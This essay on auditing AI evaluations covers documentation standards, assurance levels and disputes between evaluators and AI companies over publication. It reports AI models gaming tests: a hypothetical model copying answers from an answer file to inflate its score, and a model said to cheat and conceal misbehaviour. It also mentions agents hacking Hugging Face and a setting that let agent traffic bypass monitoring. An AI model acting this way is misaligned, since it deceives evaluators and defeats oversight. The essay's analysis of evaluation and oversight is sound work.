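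Under AS 1215, if a file later seems to lack a record of some of the work, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that they did it. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough alone. ISAE 3000 is less strict, since its guidance accepts that another practitioner may have to ask the person who prepared the file about details. The stricter rule seems better for AI evaluation, because that person may be working for a developer by the time anyone asks.

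American auditors must complete the file within 14 days of releasing the report, down from 45, whereas ISAE 3000 ordinarily allows 60 days from the date of the report. Bramwell explains in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that shortening the American deadline leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly. Smaller firms have to meet the 14-day deadline only for financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Under both sets of rules, the auditor must have the evidence before issuing the report, so the extra days are for filing, not further testing.

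Once the audit file is finished, auditors can't delete anything from it until the retention period ends, which is seven years under AS 1215 and ordinarily at least five under ISAE 3000. They can still add material if they record the date, the reason and who added it. ISAE 3000 also requires the name of whoever reviewed the change. An AI auditor could timestamp a hash of the finished file to help show that nothing has been deleted since.

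Long retention may matter even more in AI, because a developer can retire a model within a few years, and then nobody can repeat the run. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since the transcripts would take up only about 20 gigabytes even if all 500 tasks used their full budget of 10 million tokens. No auditor could read that much text, so the notes should also record the search terms, or the model and prompt, that the auditor used to find the relevant parts.

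MIA's *ISAE 3000 Revised Updated 2022* (2022), the Malaysian accountancy institute's edition of the standard, lets auditors leave superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking out of the file. This is sensible, because auditors would probably stop writing down half-formed ideas if they had to keep them all. But an earlier scoring run with a different result is evidence and should stay in the file, even if the auditor thinks of it as a draft.

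An amended version of PCAOB's *AS 1215* takes effect on 15 December 2026. It changes two paragraphs slightly and leaves all of these rules in place.

### How much assurance a conclusion gives

Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the information is right in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they noticed anything that suggested a material error.

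In the 500-task example, an auditor who only checked the count in the scorer's output could honestly report that they found no sign that the score of 404 was wrong. An auditor who searched the transcripts would have found the copied answers. Readers could easily mistake the first kind of audit for the second, which is why ISAE 3000 requires a limited-assurance report to state that its assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

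Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels for audits of the most advanced AI developers.

| Level | Typical audit | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, mostly through ordinary model access | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
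| 3, high | Several years, with full access to every model | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, including inspections of hardware | Very little, if the methods work |

They recommend level 1 as a starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe the definitions as preliminary sketches, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January. The labels are still useful because using them requires the auditor to say what the audit could have missed. For example, a level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader who sees the level knows that three more months of testing might have changed that finding.

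A single label for a whole report can still mislead. The auditor of the 500-task test could be almost certain about the copied answers but have only the developer's word for which model produced them. ISAE 3000 allows auditors to give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance, and AI auditors would do well to do this.

Findings about AI systems also go out of date quickly. After issuing a report under ISAE 3000, auditors must respond if they learn of facts that might have changed it, but they don't have to keep testing. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, such as when the developer changes the model. An auditor can prepare for this by listing those assumptions in the note.

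### Plans, deviations and missing evidence

Several US states have passed laws on independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that these bodies record a plan before testing. The plan would state the question, the system version, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator would document and justify any later change, and separate planned tests from exploratory ones in the report.

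Exploratory findings can be as strong as registered ones. If the auditor found the answer file by accident, the transcripts would still show the 14 copied answers. Labeling a finding as exploratory matters more for statistical patterns, which may be due to chance if the auditor tried many comparisons.

Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to log each request for further access, with the reason, the timing and its effect on the assessment. If the company refuses, or the information doesn't exist, the report should state what the evaluator couldn't assess. In their example, Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and failed to give the state's auditor general complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

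Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who can't get enough evidence can give a qualified conclusion, which accepts the claim "except for" the affected part. If the missing evidence could affect most of the claim, the auditor either issues a disclaimer, expressing no conclusion, or withdraws from the work where the law allows it. An adverse conclusion means the auditor had enough evidence and found the claim badly wrong.

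Kalkar and colleagues argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that companies can't manipulate an assessment by withholding access. This works only if the people who rely on the result don't treat it as a pass. A developer who expects to fail would much rather get that result, and can do so by refusing access. Regulators and buyers should therefore decide beforehand what happens when evidence is missing. The simplest rule is to withhold approval until the developer supplies the evidence.

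### Recording each judgement separately

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) applies similar ideas to individual model answers. It calls each recorded judgement an attestation, although its example has no signature. Every judgement belongs to a chain that runs from a broad requirement to a specific criterion, a prompt, the model's answer and the attestation.

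In their invented example, a public health chatbot must not give advice that would spread measles. One criterion is that it must ask about vaccination status when it doesn't know it. A user asks whether public transport is safe during an outbreak, and the chatbot answers that it generally is, without asking. An expert then records three things:

- The outcome is a fail. The alternatives are a pass and "cannot be determined".
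- The criterion is appropriate, because it covers what went wrong.
- The evidence is sufficient, because one bad answer is enough to show a failure.

The most useful part is the separate record of whether the evidence is sufficient. A single answer can show that the chatbot sometimes fails to ask, but not that it always asks. If the evidence is insufficient, the software won't accept a pass or a fail. An expert still has to decide what counts as sufficient, so a careless expert could approve a pass after a single good answer.

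The method also measures coverage, the share of criteria with a recorded outcome, weighted by how much harm a failure could do. If there were only two criteria, the vaccination criterion with a weight of 3 and another with a weight of 1, testing only the first would give 75% coverage. Criteria marked "cannot be determined" count towards coverage, so an evaluation that settled nothing could still have 100% coverage. Hollek and colleagues therefore always show coverage beside the rates of passes, fails and undetermined outcomes.

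The printed example would not satisfy a financial auditor. It describes the expert only as a specialist in epidemiology and gives no date, reviewer or chatbot version.

### A complete note for the 500-task test

Suppose the registered plan says that copied answers don't count but has no rule for tasks with missing files. The auditor's note might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model solved 404 of 500 tasks (80.8%) and therefore passed. |
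| Criteria | Plan timestamped 9 November 2026. Pass mark of 400 out of 500. Answers copied from an answer file count as unsolved. No rule for missing files. |
| System | Developer and model name, version dated 2 November 2026. Inspect, one attempt per task, limit of 10 million tokens. |
| Access | All transcripts, task files and scoring code. No access to the model. The developer confirmed the version in writing, but the auditor couldn't check it. |
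| Procedure | 1. Compared the transcripts with their published hash and recounted the score. 2. Searched all transcripts for the answer file and read every match. 3. Read 100 of the other successes, drawn at random with seed 17. 4. Opened the files of the 20 tasks that the developer called impossible. |
| Change of plan | The auditor added step 2 on 20 November, after a challenger reported copying. |
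| Evidence | The hash matched and the recount gave 404. The model opened the answer file in 17 successful tasks and copied from it in 14 (task numbers attached). The random sample showed no other shortcuts. All 20 disputed tasks lacked a necessary file, and the scorer had counted them as failures. |
| Contrary evidence | In 3 of the 17 tasks, the model had a working solution before it opened the file, so these still count. The developer replied that finding the file was resourceful, but the plan makes no exception for this. |
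| Conclusion | The score of 404 is wrong, and the transcripts support 390. The evidence is insufficient to decide whether the model passed. |
| Confidence | Very high that 404 is too high. Moderate that 390 is exact. No independent check of which model ran. |
| Next step | Repair the 20 tasks, register a rule for scoring them and run each once. |
| Lapses if | The developer changes the model. |
| Author | Auditor A, 24 November 2026 |
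| Reviewer | Auditor B, 26 November 2026. Reread the 17 transcripts and would have counted one more as copied, for a score of 389. |

The auditor agrees with neither the challenger nor the developer about the verdict, because nobody knows how the model would have done on the 20 broken tasks. The model needs 10 more successes to reach 400, so it passes if it solves at least half of the repaired tasks. It solved about 81% of the working tasks, so it would probably pass unless the broken ones are unusually hard.

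Confidence in the exact score is only moderate because the auditor read only 100 of the other 387 successes. If ten of those 387 contained a hidden shortcut, there is about a 5% chance that the sample missed all ten. Auditor B's disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion much, since a score of 389 would only raise the number of successes needed from 10 to 11. A later reader can use the disagreement to identify which transcript to look at first.

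If the model then solved 13 of the repaired tasks, the total would be 403, a pass. The auditor would record this in a new, dated entry and leave the 24 November conclusion unchanged. Otherwise, a later reader might think the original evidence had been enough for a pass.

### Who gets to read the notes

The full file lets another expert check the auditor's work, but it contains the test tasks, which a developer could use in training. Files from other tests might contain trade secrets, or details that would help someone carry out an attack or get around a model's safeguards. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem, because the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep secret. They found that existing arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's side.

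Even a general report on biological tests could draw attention to ways of misusing AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore divides information into what the public can see, what only trusted experts can see and what stays private. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to publish their purpose, methods, system settings and uncertainty, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

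Kalkar and colleagues propose five versions of the results. In the 500-task example, they might look like this.

| Reader | Proposed version | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested company and oversight body | The full report and record | The whole note, with all transcripts |
| Arbitrators and expert panels | The parts relevant to a dispute | The 17 transcripts and the rule on copying |
| Organisations that use the model | Findings relevant to their own use | The corrected score, the settings and the open question about the pass |
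| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns across many audits | How often evaluators leave answer files where models can find them |
| The public | What the test covered, the overall result and its limits | A corrected score of 390, with no verdict yet |

A regulator or court would also get the full record if the company had to fix something. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor confirms that it is fair. The confirmation matters because a company writing its own summary will be tempted to lead with the most flattering finding.

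Giving the company the full record would reveal all 500 tasks, including any that the evaluator had kept secret, and none of the five versions solves this problem. It would be safer to give the company only task numbers and hashes, and to show the tasks only to the oversight body. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company may already have seen the tasks. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive markers in the tasks so that auditors can later check whether a model has trained on them.

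Naming the exact model version can reveal technical details the developer wants to keep secret, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an arbitrary identifier would let evaluators tell versions apart without revealing anything else.

However carefully the parties divide the information, the public has to trust whoever read the full file. The evaluator could reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the notes immediately and the notes themselves after retiring the test. This would work for test tasks, which lose their value once retired, but not for instructions that would still be dangerous in ten years.

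### What accounting rules can't show about AI

The accounting standards show what two experienced standard-setters expect an auditor to write down. Much of this would transfer easily to AI evaluation, particularly the requirements to record dates, names and contrary evidence, and the ban on unrecorded changes. But the standards contain no data on whether better files lead to better judgements, even in accounting.

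The experienced-auditor test may also be harder to apply in AI, because it works best when auditors share training and criteria. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI auditing does not yet have generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. Two experienced evaluators could fully understand a file and still disagree about whether the model copied an answer.

The closest trial so far is by Kim and colleagues, who adapted a report template from business accounting as part of a wider assurance process. They tried the process on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They found problems specific to each system, but they ran both trials themselves and say that larger and longer studies are still needed.

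Researchers could test the notes directly by giving a second auditor the file without the conclusion and seeing whether they reach the same one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar way to inspect auditors, in which a second auditor with equivalent access repeats the audit. For the 500-task test, the second auditor would need only the stored files, not the model, so the check would take days rather than months. If the two auditors disagreed, researchers could use the notes to find where their reasoning differed.

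## Disputes between evaluators and companies, and the rules for settling them

Two auditors who disagree about a result can usually both publish their views, but an evaluator that disagrees with the company it tested may not be able to, because the company controls access to the model and often has a contractual say over publication. The best-documented disputes are therefore more often about publication than accuracy.

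### How OpenAI reviewed METR's reports

METR, the nonprofit that now works inside Anthropic, has also tested several OpenAI models under non-disclosure agreements. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR (2026) included the same note in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June.

OpenAI had earlier reviewed METR's report on GPT-5. In a forum comment, Lucas Sato of METR said METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report, but that none of this affected its conclusions or tone. Without those reasoning extracts, readers had less evidence for checking METR's interpretation.

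The GPT-5.6 Sol report contains the sort of judgement a company might want to influence. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. When METR followed its usual rule and counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks of about 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust.

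METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review would look only for confidential information, and METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI did let METR report that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which is mildly reassuring. However, METR also concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if METR had concluded the opposite.

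The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) give the company broad rights over what outside testers publish. Testers need written approval before they publish. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them, so without approval a tester can't publish even a score it calculated itself. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. Another exempts non-commercial research on the generally available version of a model, so a researcher with that clause could repeat the test after release and publish the result, though too late to affect the decision to release.

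OpenAI has accepted weaker rights elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta shared non-public information for METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval. The GPT-5.6 Sol report, which did need approval, came out about five weeks later. It may have involved information of a different sensitivity, but the earlier report shows that companies will sometimes share non-public information without a veto over publication.

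### Two cases where the parties revised or extended the work

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report was closer to an exchange between equals. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR followed up on the arguments and obtained further evidence, and both sides revised their documents several times.

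This is how a review should work when either side may be wrong. But readers who see only the final versions can't tell which changes fixed mistakes and which softened a conclusion. METR's appendix describing the process helps, but a list of the changes to each conclusion would help more.

In July and August 2026, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after early drafts of their report exposed open questions and limitations, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. Charnock and colleagues note that the team still couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. The team also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

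The published report, excerpted in the research blog beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says otherwise. Such a statement tells readers whether the redactions matter, and a company gives up very little by allowing it.

### The argument over publication in October 2026

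In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access. The dispute then became about what evaluators could say. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026), both companies had sought significant control over publication because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It isn't clear whether the Reuters story influenced this. Anthropic also said that it couldn't make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic came out heavily redacted.

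Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Sam Altman's stronger pledge from September. Both commitments were voluntary, so the assessors had little power to insist on the stronger one.

### Objections to the evaluator

People sometimes object to the evaluator rather than the findings. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident was married to someone who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies.

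The reply deals with the timing and the money, but not with the broader worry that everyone in a small field knows everyone else. How much this matters depends on whether others can read the evidence. In the 500-task example, a friendship between the auditor and the developer wouldn't change what the 14 transcripts show, and a challenger can read them. When the evidence is confidential, readers have only the evaluator's word, so personal ties are a much stronger reason for doubt.

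### Disputes that never become public

Most of these cases involve METR, which describes its terms in unusual detail and doesn't depend on the companies for money. An evaluator that needs the next contract has more reason to accept an edit quietly. If the contract terms are confidential, the evaluator may not be free to say that the company had a veto.

Outsiders therefore can't count how many reports companies have blocked, how many findings evaluators dropped during negotiations, or how many evaluators refused the terms and left. Nearly all the cases above ended with a published report, which is partly why they are known, and this probably makes prior review look gentler than it is. On the other hand, many reviews may only correct a detail such as a date, and nobody writes about those.

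A register that lists each evaluation when it starts would help here too, because readers could see which evaluations never produced a report, although they still wouldn't know what the parties had argued about.

### Whether companies act on findings

A company can also let a critical report be published and then do nothing about it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, examined public evidence of how companies responded to reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

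| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |
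| Adverse findings that policymakers had taken up | 40 of 211 |
| Cases of binding policy action | 1 |

The 86% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a response. To count as responding, a company had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a changed model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem without saying why would count as not responding. If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57%, but the researchers would still have measured 14%.

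A good rebuttal wouldn't count as a mitigation. If an evaluator reports that a safeguard failed, and the company shows that the evaluator had accidentally switched it off, the company has answered the finding properly but has nothing to fix.

The researchers therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently in ways others can verify. One of them, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' proposal for embedded assessments, so he isn't neutral on whether evaluators need more power. But the conclusion would matter even if companies had fixed most of the problems. A hospital that reads about a dangerous flaw needs to know whether the version it uses still has it, and for most of these findings it couldn't learn that from the company's public statements.

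As a remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a follow-up report listing the recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to adopt them, then report periodically on its progress. If the developer also had to give reasons for rejecting the others, a later count could distinguish recommendations it rebutted from those it ignored.

### Checking, replying, delaying and blocking

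A company that asks to "review" a report may want any of several rights, and some take much more control from the evaluator than others.

| Right | Use in the 500-task example | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Check facts and confidential details | Show that 20 tasks lacked files; ask the evaluator to remove a server address | Small, if the evaluator decides what to change |
| Reply | Argue in print that finding the answer file was resourceful | None, if the finding stays as written |
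| Delay | Ask for 30 days before anyone sees the score of 390 | Depends on what the company can do in those 30 days |
| Block | Refuse permission to publish the score | The company decides what the public learns |

Letting developers check a report can improve it, because they know things about their models that evaluators don't. For example, according to OpenAI's May 2026 guidance, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tests when the agent software condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. An evaluator who used simpler software would have underestimated the model, and OpenAI could have pointed this out.

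A company may be more likely to point out an evaluator's error when the error makes its model look worse. A developer gains from a high score on a coding test and from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If it points out only the errors that hurt it, the final report will be more biased overall, even though some results will be more accurate. Not every company comment is self-serving. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to include at least one run with its own coding tool, Codex, which would tend to raise scores on dangerous abilities too. Evaluators can guard against selective corrections by asking the company in writing, before it sees the score, to list every problem it knows of with the test set-up.

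Letting the company reply is the least troublesome way to handle a dispute, because readers get both arguments and the evaluator keeps its conclusion. The company may have more money to promote its version, but it would have that advantage even if replies weren't allowed.

A short delay in publishing an evaluator's report is sometimes necessary. In a trial inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could let an AI agent's traffic bypass the company's monitoring entirely. Publishing that before Anthropic had fixed the problem would have been reckless. But a delay can make a report useless. If an evaluator finds on 1 December that a model fails a safety test, and the company releases the model on 10 December but doesn't allow publication until the 31st, people spend three weeks deciding whether to use the model without knowing about the failure. A reasonable rule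 would let a company delay a report on an unreleased model only until the model is released.

Blocking reports does the most damage because it distorts the whole public record. Suppose evaluators complete 100 evaluations, 70 of them favourable. The companies block 20 of the 30 unfavourable reports, plus 5 favourable ones that really do contain secrets. Readers then see 65 favourable reports out of 75, or 87% instead of 70%, even though every published report is accurate.

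Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would limit this effect. The company could stop publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the evaluation's purpose and dates. In the example, readers would see 25 notices without findings, 20 of them (80%) for evaluations with unfavourable results. Readers could reasonably treat a notice as a bad sign, which gives a company with a favourable report a reason to redact it instead of blocking it. Charnock and colleagues see the clause as a way to encourage companies to take part, but acknowledge that it lets a company keep adverse findings from the public.

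### Why companies want prior review

METR, which has had more of its work reviewed than most evaluators, calls it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. It values access to technical details that it can't share. If every detail might be published, companies would disclose fewer, and evaluators would go back to testing models from outside. Readers can easily learn more from a report on a company's internal logs, even with five redactions, than from a complete report on its public chatbot.

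OpenAI also gives factual accuracy as a reason for its review. That reason is fair, because a false claim that a model can help build a weapon would spread much faster than a correction. Companies have legal worries too. Charnock and colleagues note that once a company shares board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, a court may be able to demand them.

These are good reasons to let a company check facts and request redactions, but much weaker reasons to let it make the final decision. The difficult case is when the conclusion itself is the secret. If an evaluator found that a new training method had halved a company's costs, rivals would learn something valuable from that number alone. The evaluator could remove the number and state that the omission matters to the conclusion, without giving the company control over anything else.

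The grounds for redaction need careful wording. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Dario Amodei that would let a company remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

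The lists overlap, but "commercially sensitive" is much broader than a critical interest in intellectual property. Almost any serious safety finding is commercially sensitive, because customers may leave when they read it. Amodei's exception for unfavourable findings is meant to stop companies from abusing that breadth, but a company could claim that it was protecting its business and not its reputation, and somebody would have to decide whether that was true.

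### Who decides when the parties disagree

The signatories of the Forum's letter want evaluators to have full editorial control, permission to speak directly to the board, and funding that doesn't end after an unflattering report. They also want companies to set a time limit on redaction and refrain from retaliatory lawsuits. More than 200 people had signed by early October, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The letter doesn't specify who would settle a dispute over a redaction, which could still arise under full editorial control if a company insists that a paragraph contains a trade secret.

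Brundage and colleagues propose fixed points in an audit at which the company could correct factual errors in a draft, supply evidence that the auditor had missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record with an explanation of how it handled them. Any remaining disagreements would go to something like arbitration, which must not delay the audit for long. Brundage and colleagues don't specify who would arbitrate.

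Kalkar and colleagues separate two kinds of dispute. An arbitration authority would decide disputes about access. A company that objected to a request for information would have to propose an alternative, and the authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough. Its decision would be final and legally binding. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets online platforms propose other ways to meet a request for data.

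Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes about findings to a "skilled IVO panel" of one or more approved verification organisations that had no part in the original evaluation. A fund administrator, rather than either side, would choose the panel and pay it from a reserve. They adapted the idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can require an independent expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. If the company changed its system in response to a finding, the evaluator would retest it and check that the fix hadn't caused new problems. Anything still unresolved would stay visible in the record.

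If the developer in the 500-task example refused to hand over the server logs that show which model version ran, the arbitration authority would decide whether the developer had to. The dispute over the copied answers would go to the panel, which could read the 17 relevant transcripts and the rule in the registered plan.

The panel's members would have no direct stake in the verdict, unlike the companies that vote on each other's MLPerf results. But there are few qualified evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that these evaluators think alike. Panel members might also be reluctant to embarrass a colleague whose organisation could judge their own work next year. Including an expert from outside the field would help.

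Because the fund pays for the panel, a small evaluator can afford to defend its findings, but a large developer can also contest all of them at no cost. The administrator could charge the developer for objections that the panel judges baseless.

A larger gap is that these procedures are mainly for the evaluator and the company, and the company has no reason to contest a mistaken pass. A patient or rival who notices the mistake should be able to bring it to the panel, but has no obvious way to do so.

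Charnock and colleagues propose that if a company ignores a serious finding, the evaluator should go first to a senior employee formally responsible for safety, then to an oversight body such as the board, and finally to the government if nothing else has worked. They also suggest a contractual safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and a clause that preserves any whistleblowing rights. These protections matter because an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may soften its report even before the company asks for changes.

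The choice of arbitrator may matter less than what happens to the report before the arbitrator decides. A company gains by prolonging a dispute if the report can't be published until it is settled. Publishing the report on a fixed date without the disputed passage, and with a note marking the omission, would leave the company little to gain from delay and still protect any secret in the passage. Evaluators and companies could put this rule in their contracts now, without a panel or a new law.

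### State and federal rules

The table covers four US state laws on outside evaluation from 2026 and one federal proposal. It follows Kalkar and colleagues' overview of the legislation as of October.

| Measure | Registers or approves evaluators | Requires companies to be evaluated | Records mentioned | Reply or appeal mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Yes, by state designation | No | Documented methods, to qualify | None |
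| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Yes, AI auditors must register by 2029 | Not mentioned | The registry of auditors | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Yes, up to five in a pilot | No | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Not mentioned, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | The developer's published safety framework | None |
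| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed, federal) | Yes, through the Department of Commerce | Yes, large frontier developers every six months | None | None |

The entry on Illinois's safety framework comes from Charnock and colleagues, who quote parts of the law. Lawmakers appear to have given more attention to approving evaluators than to resolving disputes. But an overview with a few lines on each law could easily leave out an appeal procedure or a duty to keep files, and agencies may add such rules later.

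California's two laws mostly concern the evaluators. Under SB 813, an organisation can earn the state's designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire it. The designation could still become valuable if buyers start asking for it. Johnson reports that the governor also asked a group of experts to advise, by November, on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

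Illinois requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", according to the text that Charnock and colleagues quote. Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could apparently confirm compliance without testing every model or repeating any of the developer's safety tests. The developer also seems to choose the auditor, subject to the rules on competence and financial independence.

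Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, but companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A mistaken pass could therefore weaken the case of someone who sues the company after being harmed, and who had no chance to contest the evaluation when it took place. Courts will need access to the evaluator's notes in such cases so that the injured person can challenge the evaluation behind the certificate.

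The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in the House in July, would go furthest by requiring licensed evaluators to verify twice a year that large developers are mitigating catastrophic risks. A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would prevent developers from suing evaluators in retaliation, but people harmed by an evaluator's careless mistake couldn't sue either. A proposed Ohio law would deal with carelessness better by letting the state revoke an organisation's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

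None of the federal proposals seems likely to become law soon. In September, Curi reported a general consensus that swift action from Washington was unlikely, and the White House preferred the industry to police itself. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill circulated by Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The evaluator and the company would be left to settle disputes about smaller dangers themselves.

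Legally requiring audits may also achieve little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says it appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. Illinois has until 2028 to avoid the same result. Before then, its developers and auditors could agree on deadlines for company comments, grounds for redaction and a named arbitrator, and the state could publish a standard contract with all three.
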